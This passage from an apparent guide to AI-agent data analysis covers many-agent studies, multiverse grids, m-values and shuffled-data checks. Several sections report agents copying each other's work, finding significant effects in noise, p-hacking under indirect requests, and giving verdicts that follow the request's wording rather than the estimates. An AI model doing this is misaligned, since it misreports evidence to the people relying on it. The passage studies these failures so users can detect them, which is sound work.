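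Agreement was no more common among analysts who rated their statistical expertise highly, or in studies with larger samples. Study design seemed to matter more. The analysts agreed unanimously on nearly half of the claims from experiments but on less than a third of those from observational data. Some of the disagreement probably came from weak reanalyses. However, the analysts could read the original paper, which may have reduced disagreement by drawing them towards its method. Aczel and colleagues say preregistration would do little to reduce this kind of disagreement. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing a method because of its result, but they still register only one of several methods they could have defended.

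### 150 agents and one dataset

Studies with many human analysts are slow and expensive. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a similar study with 150 Claude Code agents for $1,558 in about 25 hours. The agents received a record of every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. Each agent had to estimate the yearly change in six features of the market. Gao and Xiao kept the agents in isolated environments because some had found and copied one another's work in trial runs.

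The agents disagreed about whether trading volume had risen or fallen. Those that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both answers are right, because the fund's price rose over the decade and investors exchanged more money for fewer shares. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates, was 10.69 percentage points across all agents, but only 0.11 to 0.25 among agents that used the same measure.

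One choice explained most of the disagreement on some questions but little of it on others, as these four examples show:

| Feature of the market | Interquartile range, all agents | Most influential choice | Variance explained | Range among agents that chose alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11–0.25 |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | 0.43 | Logarithm or original scale | 88% | 0.003–0.11 |
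| How far a trade moves the price | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% | 1.35–2.59* |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% | 1.45–2.73 |

*Leaves out six agents that used an unusual measure and disagreed widely.

To measure market efficiency, many agents calculated how well one price change predicts the next. The median trend was +1.6% a year among agents that ignored the sign of this correlation and −0.6% among those that kept it. A choice like this may be a single line of code that few readers would think to ask about.

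Gao and Xiao then tested whether agents could come to agree. After receiving written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but in no consistent direction, and the spread of estimates barely changed. Showing every agent the five top-rated reports then cut the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switches should have gone the same way. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports. Anyone who uses several agents as a check should therefore collect all their answers before letting any of them see another's.

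### Building a multiverse analysis

Most of the 150 agents repeated work that another agent had already done. It is more efficient to list the choices once and run the combinations, which is what a multiverse analysis does. Gao and Xiao assign the steps to separate agents so that none checks its own work:

1. **Reproduce the published result.** One agent writes down the paper's main claim, and a person reviews it. Another agent recomputes the estimate from the authors' data. Nothing else starts until the numbers match.
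2. **List the choices.** An agent reads the paper's design, data and code, and lists every decision with its possible options. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. **Screen them for validity.** A different agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A specification should have a theoretical justification, be statistically sound and not duplicate another. This agent also picks the significance test, before any estimate exists.
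4. **Run the grid.** An agent writes a script that combines the valid options for the four to eight most important decisions and holds the others at a default. Five decisions with three options each would already give 3^5, or 243, specifications.
5. **Cross-examine the work.** Another agent checks the script against the approved list and the raw data, and sends it back if it finds a serious error.
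6. **Compare the results with the paper.** The last agents look up what the authors wrote about the choices that turned out to matter, and compile a report from the script's output.

The fifth step found five errors serious enough to stop the process and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and the resulting numbers would have looked plausible.

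Gao and Xiao applied this procedure to ten papers from a management journal and estimated 1,755 specifications. Running the models cost between $28 and $96 per paper, not counting people's time. In six of the ten papers, the estimate for the main result had the published direction in at least 93% of specifications. Only two papers had a main result that was both in the published direction and significant at the 0.05 level in more than half of specifications.

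The gap often came from a choice about how to calculate uncertainty. In one paper, the treatment applied to whole geographic areas, but the authors calculated standard errors as if smaller units had received it independently. When the agents accounted for this, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The median estimated effect across the grid was about 1.2 times the published figure. The authors probably got the direction of the effect right but overstated their certainty.

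Five of the ten papers contained an explicit claim of robustness that failed on the paper's own data. When authors gave a reason for an important choice, the grid often supported it. Readers of an agent's report should therefore look hardest at the choices it does not discuss.

These ten papers cannot show how common fragile results are. Gao and Xiao drew only five at random and chose the others either while building the system or because of their subject. They also keep the papers' identities and full results confidential to protect the authors, so outsiders cannot check the individual verdicts.

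### One paper under 216 specifications

One of the ten papers, which Gao and Xiao call Paper A, studies how a policy that began on a single date affected people's later behaviour. It compares cases just before and just after that date, a method called regression discontinuity. The grid varied the sample, the definition of the outcome, the width of the window around the date, and the shape and weighting of the fitted curves. The estimated effect was positive in all 216 specifications.

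The size of the effect was less certain. The paper adjusted for several variables measured after the policy began, which the policy could have changed. Two of them jumped when the policy took effect. Without the adjustments, the median estimate was about half the published one.

Significance depended heavily on how the outcome was defined. Overall, 30% of specifications were significant, but the share was 58% with the published definition and only 2% with an alternative one.

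The 216 positive results all come from the same data, and some of the specifications turned out to be duplicates, so they shouldn't be counted as 216 separate pieces of evidence. A chance jump at the right date could make every one of them positive. Gao and Xiao therefore repeated the analysis with 172 false dates. The median estimate at the real date was unusual compared with the medians at the false dates (p = 0.035).

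This test also involved analytical choices. In an earlier version, many of the windows around the false dates included the real date, and the p-value was 0.09. Moving the false dates further from the real one was a sensible correction, but it brought the p-value below 0.05. Another AI model later rejected this type of test entirely because calendar dates are not assigned at random. Someone using Paper A could reasonably rely on the direction of the effect and plan for about half its published size.

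### How models and beliefs shift the choices

Analysts sometimes disagree because they are estimating different things, as with dollars and shares. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, reduced this source of disagreement by telling agents exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents studied three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold political positions that fit their ideology more closely. An AI auditor passed 67% of the 4,946 runs. On the television question, even the estimates from runs that passed ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which control variables to use and which election years to combine.

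Bertran and colleagues also varied the model and the instructions. On two of the three questions, different models given the same instructions often reached different conclusions. The instructions mattered most when they put pressure on the agents. Agents encouraged to hunt for support declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that it was implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the strongest pressure and 21% of runs with sceptical instructions, but among the runs it approved, agents encouraged to hunt for support still declared the hypothesis supported more often.

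Miao and colleagues applied less pressure, telling agents with opposing beliefs to analyse the data rigorously, but the two sides still came to opposite conclusions. The logs show that the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round of ten specifications. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, and diverged further when each agent picked its final specification.

For example, two agents found a similar negative association between immigration and support for the welfare state. The agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that other differences between countries explained the association, and decided to adjust for them. A competent analyst could defend either response, which helps to explain why AI and human reviewers passed most of the analyses they saw. The results also depended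 on the measure of immigration. They tended to be negative for the number of immigrants already in a country and positive for the rate of arrival, which pro-immigration agents used more often.

The newest models may be less susceptible to an assigned belief. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got a similar split with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. But the same data still support a range of defensible estimates, and a less biased agent has to choose among them.

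### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, to show how unusual a reported result is among the acceptable analyses of the same data. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks what would happen with other data. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks what would happen with other analyses:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

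The result is usually a z-statistic, an estimate divided by its standard error. Suppose a report finds that a training programme raises earnings, with a z-statistic of 2.4. Agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of the same data, and six of them (3%) have a z-statistic of 2.4 or more. The m-value is twice that share, or 0.06.

To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 60 agents, 20 for each of two opposing beliefs and 20 with no stated belief. Each agent logged about 100 specifications. An AI review and some basic checks reduced the total from about 6,000 to 4,392, at a cost of roughly $100. The specifications are far from independent because each agent built on its own earlier attempts, so Miao and colleagues resampled whole runs when calculating the uncertainty.

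The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Miao and colleagues placed 897 specifications from 42 human research teams within this distribution. If the human results had been random draws from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and 40% among statistically significant results.

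Miao and colleagues interpret this excess as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but the agents' limits could account for part of the excess. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried, so a human result could look extreme because the agents never ran that kind of analysis.

The m-value also depends on which analyses are included in the comparison. In the training example, suppose someone adds 100 analyses by sceptical agents, none with a z-statistic as high as 2.4. Six of the 300 analyses now have a z-statistic at least that high, and the m-value falls from 0.06 to 0.04, which is below the 0.05 threshold, even though the report's data and method have not changed.

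A high m-value is not much reassurance either. On the immigration question, one team could report a z-statistic of 2.2 and another −2.2. Both results would be significant despite contradicting each other, and neither would have an m-value below 0.05, because both lie within the range of the agents' results. The m-value can also fail to reveal selective reporting. Gunsilius and colleagues describe an agent that tested six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate. About 12% of 811 comparison analyses were at least as negative, so its m-value was 0.23, well above 0.05.

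A typical result can still be wrong. If most analysts omit an essential control variable, the one who includes it may get the most unusual result. The full distribution of estimates, sorted by analytical choice, is therefore more informative than the m-value alone. For the immigration data, it would show that 71% of the estimates were negative and that this share depended heavily on how immigration was measured.

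### Who decides which specifications count?

A multiverse analysis can mislead if it gives good and bad specifications equal weight, an objection that Gao and Xiao trace to the researchers who developed specification curves. Suppose older patients are more likely to take a certain drug and more likely to die, and an agent runs 100 specifications to test whether the drug is harmful. The 50 that adjust for age show no harm, and the 50 that don't adjust for it show harm. It would be wrong to report that the evidence for harm is 50% robust, because the specifications that show harm fail to account for age.

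The percentage is also easy to change. If the agent adds three trivial variants of each unadjusted specification, 200 of the 250 specifications, or 80%, will show harm. The percentage of specifications that support a claim is therefore not the probability that the claim is true.

Screeners disagree, which limits how well screening can solve this problem. Gao and Xiao had a model from a second company repeat the whole procedure. The two models agreed on 66% of the options both had listed and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. In one of the other four, the first model chose a test under which none of 180 specifications was significant, while the second model chose a different test and found that 38% were. In another, the share of specifications supporting the paper was 10% with the first model and 46% with the second. The second model had not proposed controlling for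 a trend that predated the treatment.

Some problems affect nearly every specification in a grid. One of the ten papers looked fairly robust, with 91 of 192 specifications significant in the published direction, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" on outcomes measured before the treatment. The treatment can't have affected earlier outcomes, so something else must have produced at least part of the result. Placebo tests like this one belong in any multiverse analysis where the data allow them.

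Agents can apply general statistical rules, but someone who knows the subject should review the list of options before seeing any estimates. That person may know, for example, that a clinic changed how it recorded diagnoses in 2019. If two informed people still disagree about an option, reporting the results with and without it is better than leaving the choice to one model.

### Options that agents never try

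A list of analytical choices can also be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 analytical decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the fixed list of categories used to classify them. In one of the paper's examples, an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

Agents seem to overlook some options that people use often. In Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), *AI "Errors"*, GPT-5.2 answered six questions about a European futures market 158 times, and 164 human teams had already answered the same questions. On most of the questions, the AI's estimates varied less than the human teams'. For one fairly simple question, about clients' share of trading, the middle half of the AI's estimates covered 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the human teams. On more complex questions, the AI's estimates were closer together and also centred on a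 different value from the human teams'.

The AI usually fitted a straight trend line, whereas the human teams also used average yearly changes. It rarely removed outliers or excluded the opening and closing periods of the trading day. Huang and colleagues could not share the confidential data with the model, so it wrote its code from a description, which may be why it paid little attention to outliers. They don't assume that the human teams were right, since some of their choices are debatable. But if an agent repeats the same method 158 times, its results will look more certain than they should.

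Gao and Xiao found the same pattern. All 150 of their agents fitted a trend line, and none used the average relative change, which 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study with similar questions. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Choices also varied by model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures and all the Opus agents used another. When Gao and Xiao gave the trading data to 35 agents from OpenAI, 34 of them measured volume in shares. Anyone who had run only those agents would have seen near-perfect agreement that volume was falling, and might never have considered measuring it in dollars.

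Agreement among copies of one model is therefore weak evidence. It helps to get lists of options from models made by different companies, then ask a specialist what is missing. Published papers on the same question are another good source, since their methods sections show what people in the field have done.

### When to run one

A multiverse analysis is most useful when the data are observational, several analytic choices are debatable, and someone will publish the result or act on it. It matters more when an agent chose the specification after looking at the data. An experiment with a simple outcome leaves less room for choice, though analysts in the *Nature* project still disagreed about more than half of the experimental claims.

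During exploration, a few alternatives are usually enough. An analyst can pick the three most doubtful decisions, write down two options for each and have an agent run all eight combinations. If the pattern appears in only one of them, the analyst may prefer to save the held-out data for a more promising pattern. The analyst should list the options before seeing any estimates, because otherwise the results can influence which options are added (the "garden of forking paths" problem).

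A multiverse analysis doesn't replace other checks. If every specification uses the same faulty data file, all the results will be wrong, and no choice of control variables can adjust for something that nobody recorded. A test on new data is also still needed, because a chance pattern can appear under many specifications.

### Acting on a split result

Decision-makers seldom need the share of significant specifications. Suppose a hospital is considering follow-up calls to discharged patients, at $40 per patient. If each readmission costs $10,000, the calls pay for themselves once they prevent readmission in 0.4% of patients. An agent runs 96 specifications, and the estimated effect is above that level in 58 of them (60%), so a majority vote would favour the calls.

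Sorting the results by choice shows that they depend heavily on which readmissions are counted. Half of the specifications count only readmissions to the same hospital, and all 48 of these favour the calls. The other half count readmissions to any hospital, and only 10 of those 48 favour the calls. Perhaps some patients who received a call were readmitted elsewhere. If the aim is to keep patients well, readmissions to any hospital are the right outcome, and the evidence for the calls is poor. If the aim is only to reduce this hospital's own costs, the same-hospital results support the calls. The results differ because the specifications address two different questions, and the hospital has to decide which one it wants answered.

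In other cases, evidence can rule out an option. Paper A's control variables jumped when the policy began, which was a good reason to drop them. Ideally, whoever rules out an option should not know which conclusion that favours. The report should give the reason for rejecting the option and the results under it.

If several options remain and the conclusion still depends on which one the analyst picks, the analyst should report that these data do not settle the question, and give the range of estimates and the choice responsible for it. A decision-maker who can wait should collect data that would resolve that choice, for example by tracing patients who were readmitted elsewhere. One who can't wait should look for an action that would be acceptable under either answer, such as trying the calls on one ward for three months. If being wrong would cause irreversible harm, the most cautious defensible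 estimate is a better guide than the average of all the estimates.

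## Testing whether a conclusion comes from noise or from the wording of the request

A multiverse analysis is wasted effort if the agent would have drawn the same conclusion from random numbers, or drew it only because the user seemed to want it. Two tests that take less work can catch such conclusions first. The user can give the agent a copy of the data with any real pattern removed, and can also reword the request without changing the data.

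*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) says a reliable analyst needs both the skill to choose sound methods and the integrity not to give in to pressure for a particular answer. An agent that finds patterns in noise may lack either one, but if an agent's answer changes with the wording of the request, the problem is integrity.

### Removing the signal

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for yes-or-no questions. One of its examples is whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better academic results.

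1. **Shuffle each column separately.** The average class size and the average test score stay the same, but each school's class size now sits beside some other school's score, so any real relationship is gone.
2. **Vary details that shouldn't matter.** The user adds irrelevant columns, replaces the column names with generic labels, swaps the names around while leaving the data and descriptions alone, or opens the request with a strong belief that the answer is yes, or that it is no.
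3. **Run the agent many times on both versions.** Rewolinski and colleagues ran each of the five variations 20 times, which gave 100 runs on the real data and 100 on shuffled data. Every run ended with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).
4. **Compare the scores.**

For the Yes check, they test whether the average score on the real data is above 50. For the Overlap check, they measure how much the real and shuffled scores coincide. Picture each set of scores as a smooth curve with an area of 1 beneath it, and at every point take the lower of the two curves. The area under that lower line is the overlap:

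overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of scores have nothing in common, and 1 means they are identical. Suppose 80% of the shuffled runs score low, 15% in the middle and 5% high, while the real runs split 10%, 30% and 60%. Adding the smaller share in each band (10%, 15% and 5%) gives an overlap of 0.30. Rewolinski and colleagues count anything below 0.2 as a pass, but users can choose their own threshold.

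### Results on 11 datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from published research. Five passed both checks and five failed both.

| Question | Average score, shuffled | Average score, real | Overlap | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get better ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
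| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between monkey groups? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
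| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified web page help dyslexic people read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

On the school data, the average score over 100 runs was 55.8, which leaned towards yes and was far enough above 50 to pass the first check (p = 0.0016). But the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points. If they followed a bell curve, nearly four in ten runs would have leaned towards no. The school data failed the second check because the overlap between real and shuffled scores was 0.280, above the threshold of 0.2. The mortgage data had a slightly lower average but passed both checks, because its shuffled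 scores stayed close to 30 and few real runs scored that low.

The agent's yes on the school question seems to be grounded in the data, though Rewolinski and colleagues suggest it may not be. The average score was 38 points higher on the real data than on the shuffled data, a bigger gap than for the mortgages, so the agent was responding to a real pattern. It may have been unsure which variables to adjust for, since wealthier districts can afford smaller classes and their students tend to do better anyway. A user with a result like this should find out which choices separate the high-scoring runs from the low-scoring ones.

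Failing both checks doesn't prove a claim false, because both test only for a yes answer. When Rewolinski and colleagues artificially strengthened the pattern in the data on affairs and on web pages, the scores went down because the pattern ran against the claim in the question. A strong effect in the unexpected direction can therefore look much like noise. Asking the reverse question as well would reveal such an effect.

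### How many runs to pay for

A single run could have produced a yes on any of the 11 datasets, including the six that failed at least one check. For eight datasets, five to ten runs nearly always gave the same classification as all 100. The school data needed about 50 runs to match the full result even half the time, and the mortgage data needed nearly all 100. Two or three runs can be misleading, because if they all score above 50, the Yes check gives a p-value of about 0.0001 no matter how weak the evidence is.

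Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each of their agents' analyses. At that price, ten runs on real data and ten on shuffled data would cost about $34, and the full 200 would cost about $340. The 20-run version can expose an agent that often finds patterns in noise. It can't show that an agent rarely does, because even if none of the ten shuffled runs gives a yes, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

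Any shuffled run that ends in a yes is worth reading, because the mistake behind it could also be in the real analysis. Rewolinski and colleagues found two main causes. Sometimes the agent misread its own statistics. In one shuffled version of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children had had an affair, compared with 24.7% of people with children (p = 0.78). The p-value was 0.87 after adjusting for other variables, yet the agent concluded that having children was associated with fewer affairs and gave a score of 80. In other runs, the agent tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. On the shuffled data about children's copying, it found no effect of age but gave a score of 70 because a few differences between sites were significant.

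Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't replace these runs. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent review each analysis and predict how many of 100 slightly different reanalyses would give a higher score. The rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results of the other runs was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 1 means a perfect match in order and 0 means no relationship. Most predictions fell between 30 and 70, regardless of the actual results.

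### More demanding and more realistic comparisons

Many decisions require more than evidence that an effect is distinguishable from pure noise. A school considering hiring teachers needs to know whether smaller classes help enough to justify the salaries. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore also tried a comparison dataset whose weak signal explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The football and mortgage datasets had passed the test against pure noise but failed this one.

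Shuffling every column can also produce absurd records, such as a 20-year-old who has been married for 15 years. An agent that notices them may become more careful than it would be with real data. Similarly, agents in early trials by Gunsilius and colleagues spotted mismatches between the data and its documentation and spent time trying to reconcile them.

A more realistic test is to shuffle a single column. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from two randomised experiments, one on a workplace wellness programme and one on giving mothers financial information, and shuffled only the record of who had received the treatment. They added a fictitious treatment to data from a third study. They let GPT-6-Luna choose the outcome and the statistical model, and asked it for a compelling finding. It reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 such datasets.

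GPT-5.2-Codex did much better on Rewolinski and colleagues' shuffled data, with average scores between 7 and 32. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the request probably explains much of the difference. Rewolinski and colleagues asked one fixed question and told the agent to answer no if the evidence was weak. The shuffled-data test therefore shows little about an agent in general, so a user should run it with the exact request planned for the real data.

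### Replaying the agent to correct a p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues also use repeated runs to correct a p-value for the agent's search. They run the agent's final script on many random subsamples, each a tenth of the data, and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported. They then restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with the original request, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. The corrected value is

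corrected p = reported p × λ

where λ is the chance that the agent chooses this analysis when its p-value is that small, divided by the chance that it chooses it at all. Suppose the reported p-value is 0.01, and the agent chooses the same analysis on 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others, which is close to what Gunsilius and colleagues found. If there is no real effect, the overall chance of choosing it is 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.003, or about 0.4%. λ is then about 25, and the corrected p-value is 0.25.

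With this correction, the rate of false positives fell from 98% to 5.1% on simulated data and from 97% to 5.9% on the three altered studies. The corrected test also misses some real effects. It detected a simulated effect 50% of the time, whereas a test planned in advance would have detected it 79% of the time. The correction took between 240 and 640 extra agent runs per analysis, so it is better suited to results about to be published than to quick checks. It also assumes that the user wrote the request without looking at the data, so it doesn't account for a user who sees a disappointing result and rewrites the request.

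### When the request hints at the answer

Researchers often use "sycophancy" to mean an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that the term has no consistent definition and covers everything from agreeing with a false claim to praising the user too much. In data analysis, the important question is whether the user's wishes change the estimates, the conclusion or only the tone.

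Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, separated the conclusion from the tone. They gave a language model one of four summaries of made-up results, with one of four requests: a neutral one, one that stressed honesty, one that told the model to look only for weaknesses, and one that told it to look hard for any sign of significance. Thirty runs of each combination gave 480 responses. Another model judged whether each response reached a wrong conclusion:

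| What the results showed | Neutral | Honest | Harsh | Significance-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Under the harsh request, the model cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses, for example by citing the sample size or suspiciously uniform effects. Under the significance-seeking request, it correctly declined to claim an effect in most responses and mentioned the small sample. But it then called the result a credible null, meaning good evidence of no effect, which the study was also too small to show. Stressing honesty in the request worked no better than asking neutrally.

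The tone changed much more often than the conclusion. For every kind of result, the harsh request made the tone more negative in at least 83% of responses, even where the conclusion stayed correct.

These percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong in practice. The model interpreted a finished summary and ran no analysis, and all 30 responses in a cell concern the same summary. And a model that lists only weaknesses when asked to is following instructions. Balani and Panda don't name the model. Their judge was also inconsistent. It was supposed to record that "only" the tone had changed when the conclusion was right, but it recorded this for all 30 harsh responses about the real effect, including 29 it had marked as wrong.

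Even so, many careful users make a similar request when they ask an agent to tear a finding apart. An agent will usually raise objections to a sound result too, so objections alone are weak evidence against a finding. A specific check that could either support or undermine the finding is more informative.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, tested agents that did run the analysis. In 640 sessions, the two agents reanalysed four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents refused plain requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. The agents complied with some less direct requests and searched systematically through specifications. The results were more inflated in studies that left more room for analytical choices.

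An agent's refusal to p-hack when asked directly is weak evidence that it won't do so when the request is worded differently. The agents in Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations were asked for a compelling and defensible finding, not a significant one, yet each agent reported a significant finding more than half the time when no effect existed. They were also free to choose the outcome, whereas Asher and colleagues' agents had a published question to answer. A narrow question probably gives more protection against p-hacking than the agent's own reluctance to do it.

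### When the verdict changes but the estimates don't

The wording of a request can also change what an agent concludes from much the same numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question Miao and colleagues also used. Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral request and 20 with a confirmatory request to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The researchers recorded every estimate and the final verdict from each run.

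| Agent | Request | Significant negative estimates | Runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, and the rise from 18.7% to 26.0% could be chance. But its verdicts went from mostly rejecting the hypothesis to almost always supporting it. Checking only the estimates would have missed the request's effect on the conclusions, and a reader who saw only the conclusions would have thought that the evidence had reversed.

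The researchers attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule sets out in advance which results would count as support, for example at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of 20 plans with the neutral request and 8 of 20 with the confirmatory request. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule supported the hypothesis.

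This can't be the whole explanation, because 18 confirmatory runs supported the hypothesis and at most 12 of those had no rule. At least six of the eight runs with a rule therefore supported it too. Some of these rules were loose, or the agent didn't apply them strictly. In one run, it decided that 16 of 18 estimates in the predicted direction were enough, whether or not they were significant. Codex wrote no explicit rules under the neutral request and only three under the confirmatory one, yet its verdicts hardly changed. A rule seems to offer little protection when the agent writes it after reading a request that favours one answer.

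Merely stating a belief had much less effect. When told that the researchers believed immigration strongly reduces support, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs and Codex in 4, and the average estimates barely changed. In Rewolinski and colleagues' experiment, the five variations, two of which were leading statements, together explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on any dataset. Miao and colleagues did get opposite conclusions from agents with opposite beliefs, but they had each agent pick one specification out of about 100. A belief has more influence when the agent must choose a single result than when it reports all of them.

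This evidence comes from one question and two agents, and the confirmatory request explicitly asked for selection. A user who writes "find the strongest case for our programme" is asking for much the same thing, perhaps without realising it.

### Writing the request and reading the answer

A neutral request names the quantity to estimate and doesn't mention the hoped-for answer. The hospital considering follow-up calls could ask the agent to "estimate how much the calls change the share of patients readmitted to any hospital within 30 days, with a 95% confidence interval." Asking the agent to show that the calls work, or to find everything wrong with them, makes the errors described above more likely.

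The user should also write the decision rule, before anyone runs the analysis. The calls pay for themselves if they prevent readmission in at least 0.4% of patients, so the rule could have three outcomes:

- If the whole confidence interval is above 0.4 percentage points, start the calls.
- If the whole interval is below 0.4, don't start them.
- If the interval includes 0.4, the data don't settle the question.

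The last outcome guards against the mistake that Balani and Panda's model made with the small study. If the estimated reduction is 0.2 points and the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.5, then under the rule the hospital doesn't yet know whether the calls work, though an agent might report that they don't.

The agent should save its estimates in a table, separate from its written conclusion. The user should read the table and apply the rule before reading the conclusion. If the two disagree, the user should follow the rule and find out why the agent didn't. This check would have caught most of Claude Code's 18 supportive verdicts, since only about a quarter of the estimates behind them were negative and significant.

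The user can test the wording directly by running three versions of the request (neutral, leaning towards yes and leaning towards no) several times each, with a new session for every run. If the estimates agree but the verdicts differ, the user can keep the estimates and ignore the verdicts. If the estimates also differ, the agent is choosing its specifications to suit the request, and the user should fix the specification in advance or run a multiverse analysis.

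Agents' verdicts also vary between runs when the wording stays the same, so a small difference between wordings is weak evidence that the wording caused it. With five runs of each wording, a change from no supportive verdicts to five is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008), but a change from one to four easily could be (p = 0.21).

### Stable answers that are still wrong

Rewolinski and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can give the same biased answer every time. In the earlier example, doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients. An agent asked whether patients on the drug die more often answers yes in every run on the real data, because they do. It answers no on shuffled data, because shuffling breaks every link in the data, including the one between the drug and how ill the patients were. The result passes both checks and doesn't depend on the wording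 of the question, but the drug may be harmless.

A repeated coding mistake, like the one that dropped the same 184 cases from run after run of the eye study, can pass in the same way.

The Yes check can also make a finding look more certain than it is. Its p-value measures how consistently the agent says yes to one dataset, and it can become tiny with enough runs. If the dataset contains a chance pattern, that pattern will be present in all 100 runs. The shuffled runs offer some protection if the user makes a new shuffle for each one. The share that score as high as a typical real run then roughly estimates how often chance alone would produce such a score. If 8 of 100 new shuffles score that high, the evidence for the finding is weaker than a p-value of 0.01 in the agent's report would suggest.

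## Repeating, recoding, replicating and auditing an AI's analysis

A mistake that an agent repeats in every run comes to light only when someone else redoes part of the work or reads the record of what the agent did. There are five main ways to do this, and they catch different errors:

| Error | Rerun the code | Recode from the plan | Replicate on new data | Run an experiment | Audit the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
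| A number in the report doesn't match the code's output | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The code departs from the plan | No | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | If the auditor reads the code |
| The plan itself is wrong | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The agent dropped unfavourable attempts | No | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes |
| The pattern arose by chance | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Something else explains the association | No | No | No | Yes, with random assignment | No |

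"Indirectly" means that the result will probably fail to appear again, but nobody will learn why.

### Rerunning the code

To rerun an analysis, someone copies the original data and scripts to a clean machine, runs everything in order and compares each number in the report with the new output. This takes little time unless the scripts need repair. In the published studies that Alizadeh and colleagues gave to agents, the scripts often needed unlisted software or pointed to folders that existed only on the original researchers' computers. Claude Code fixed all of these problems, but Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

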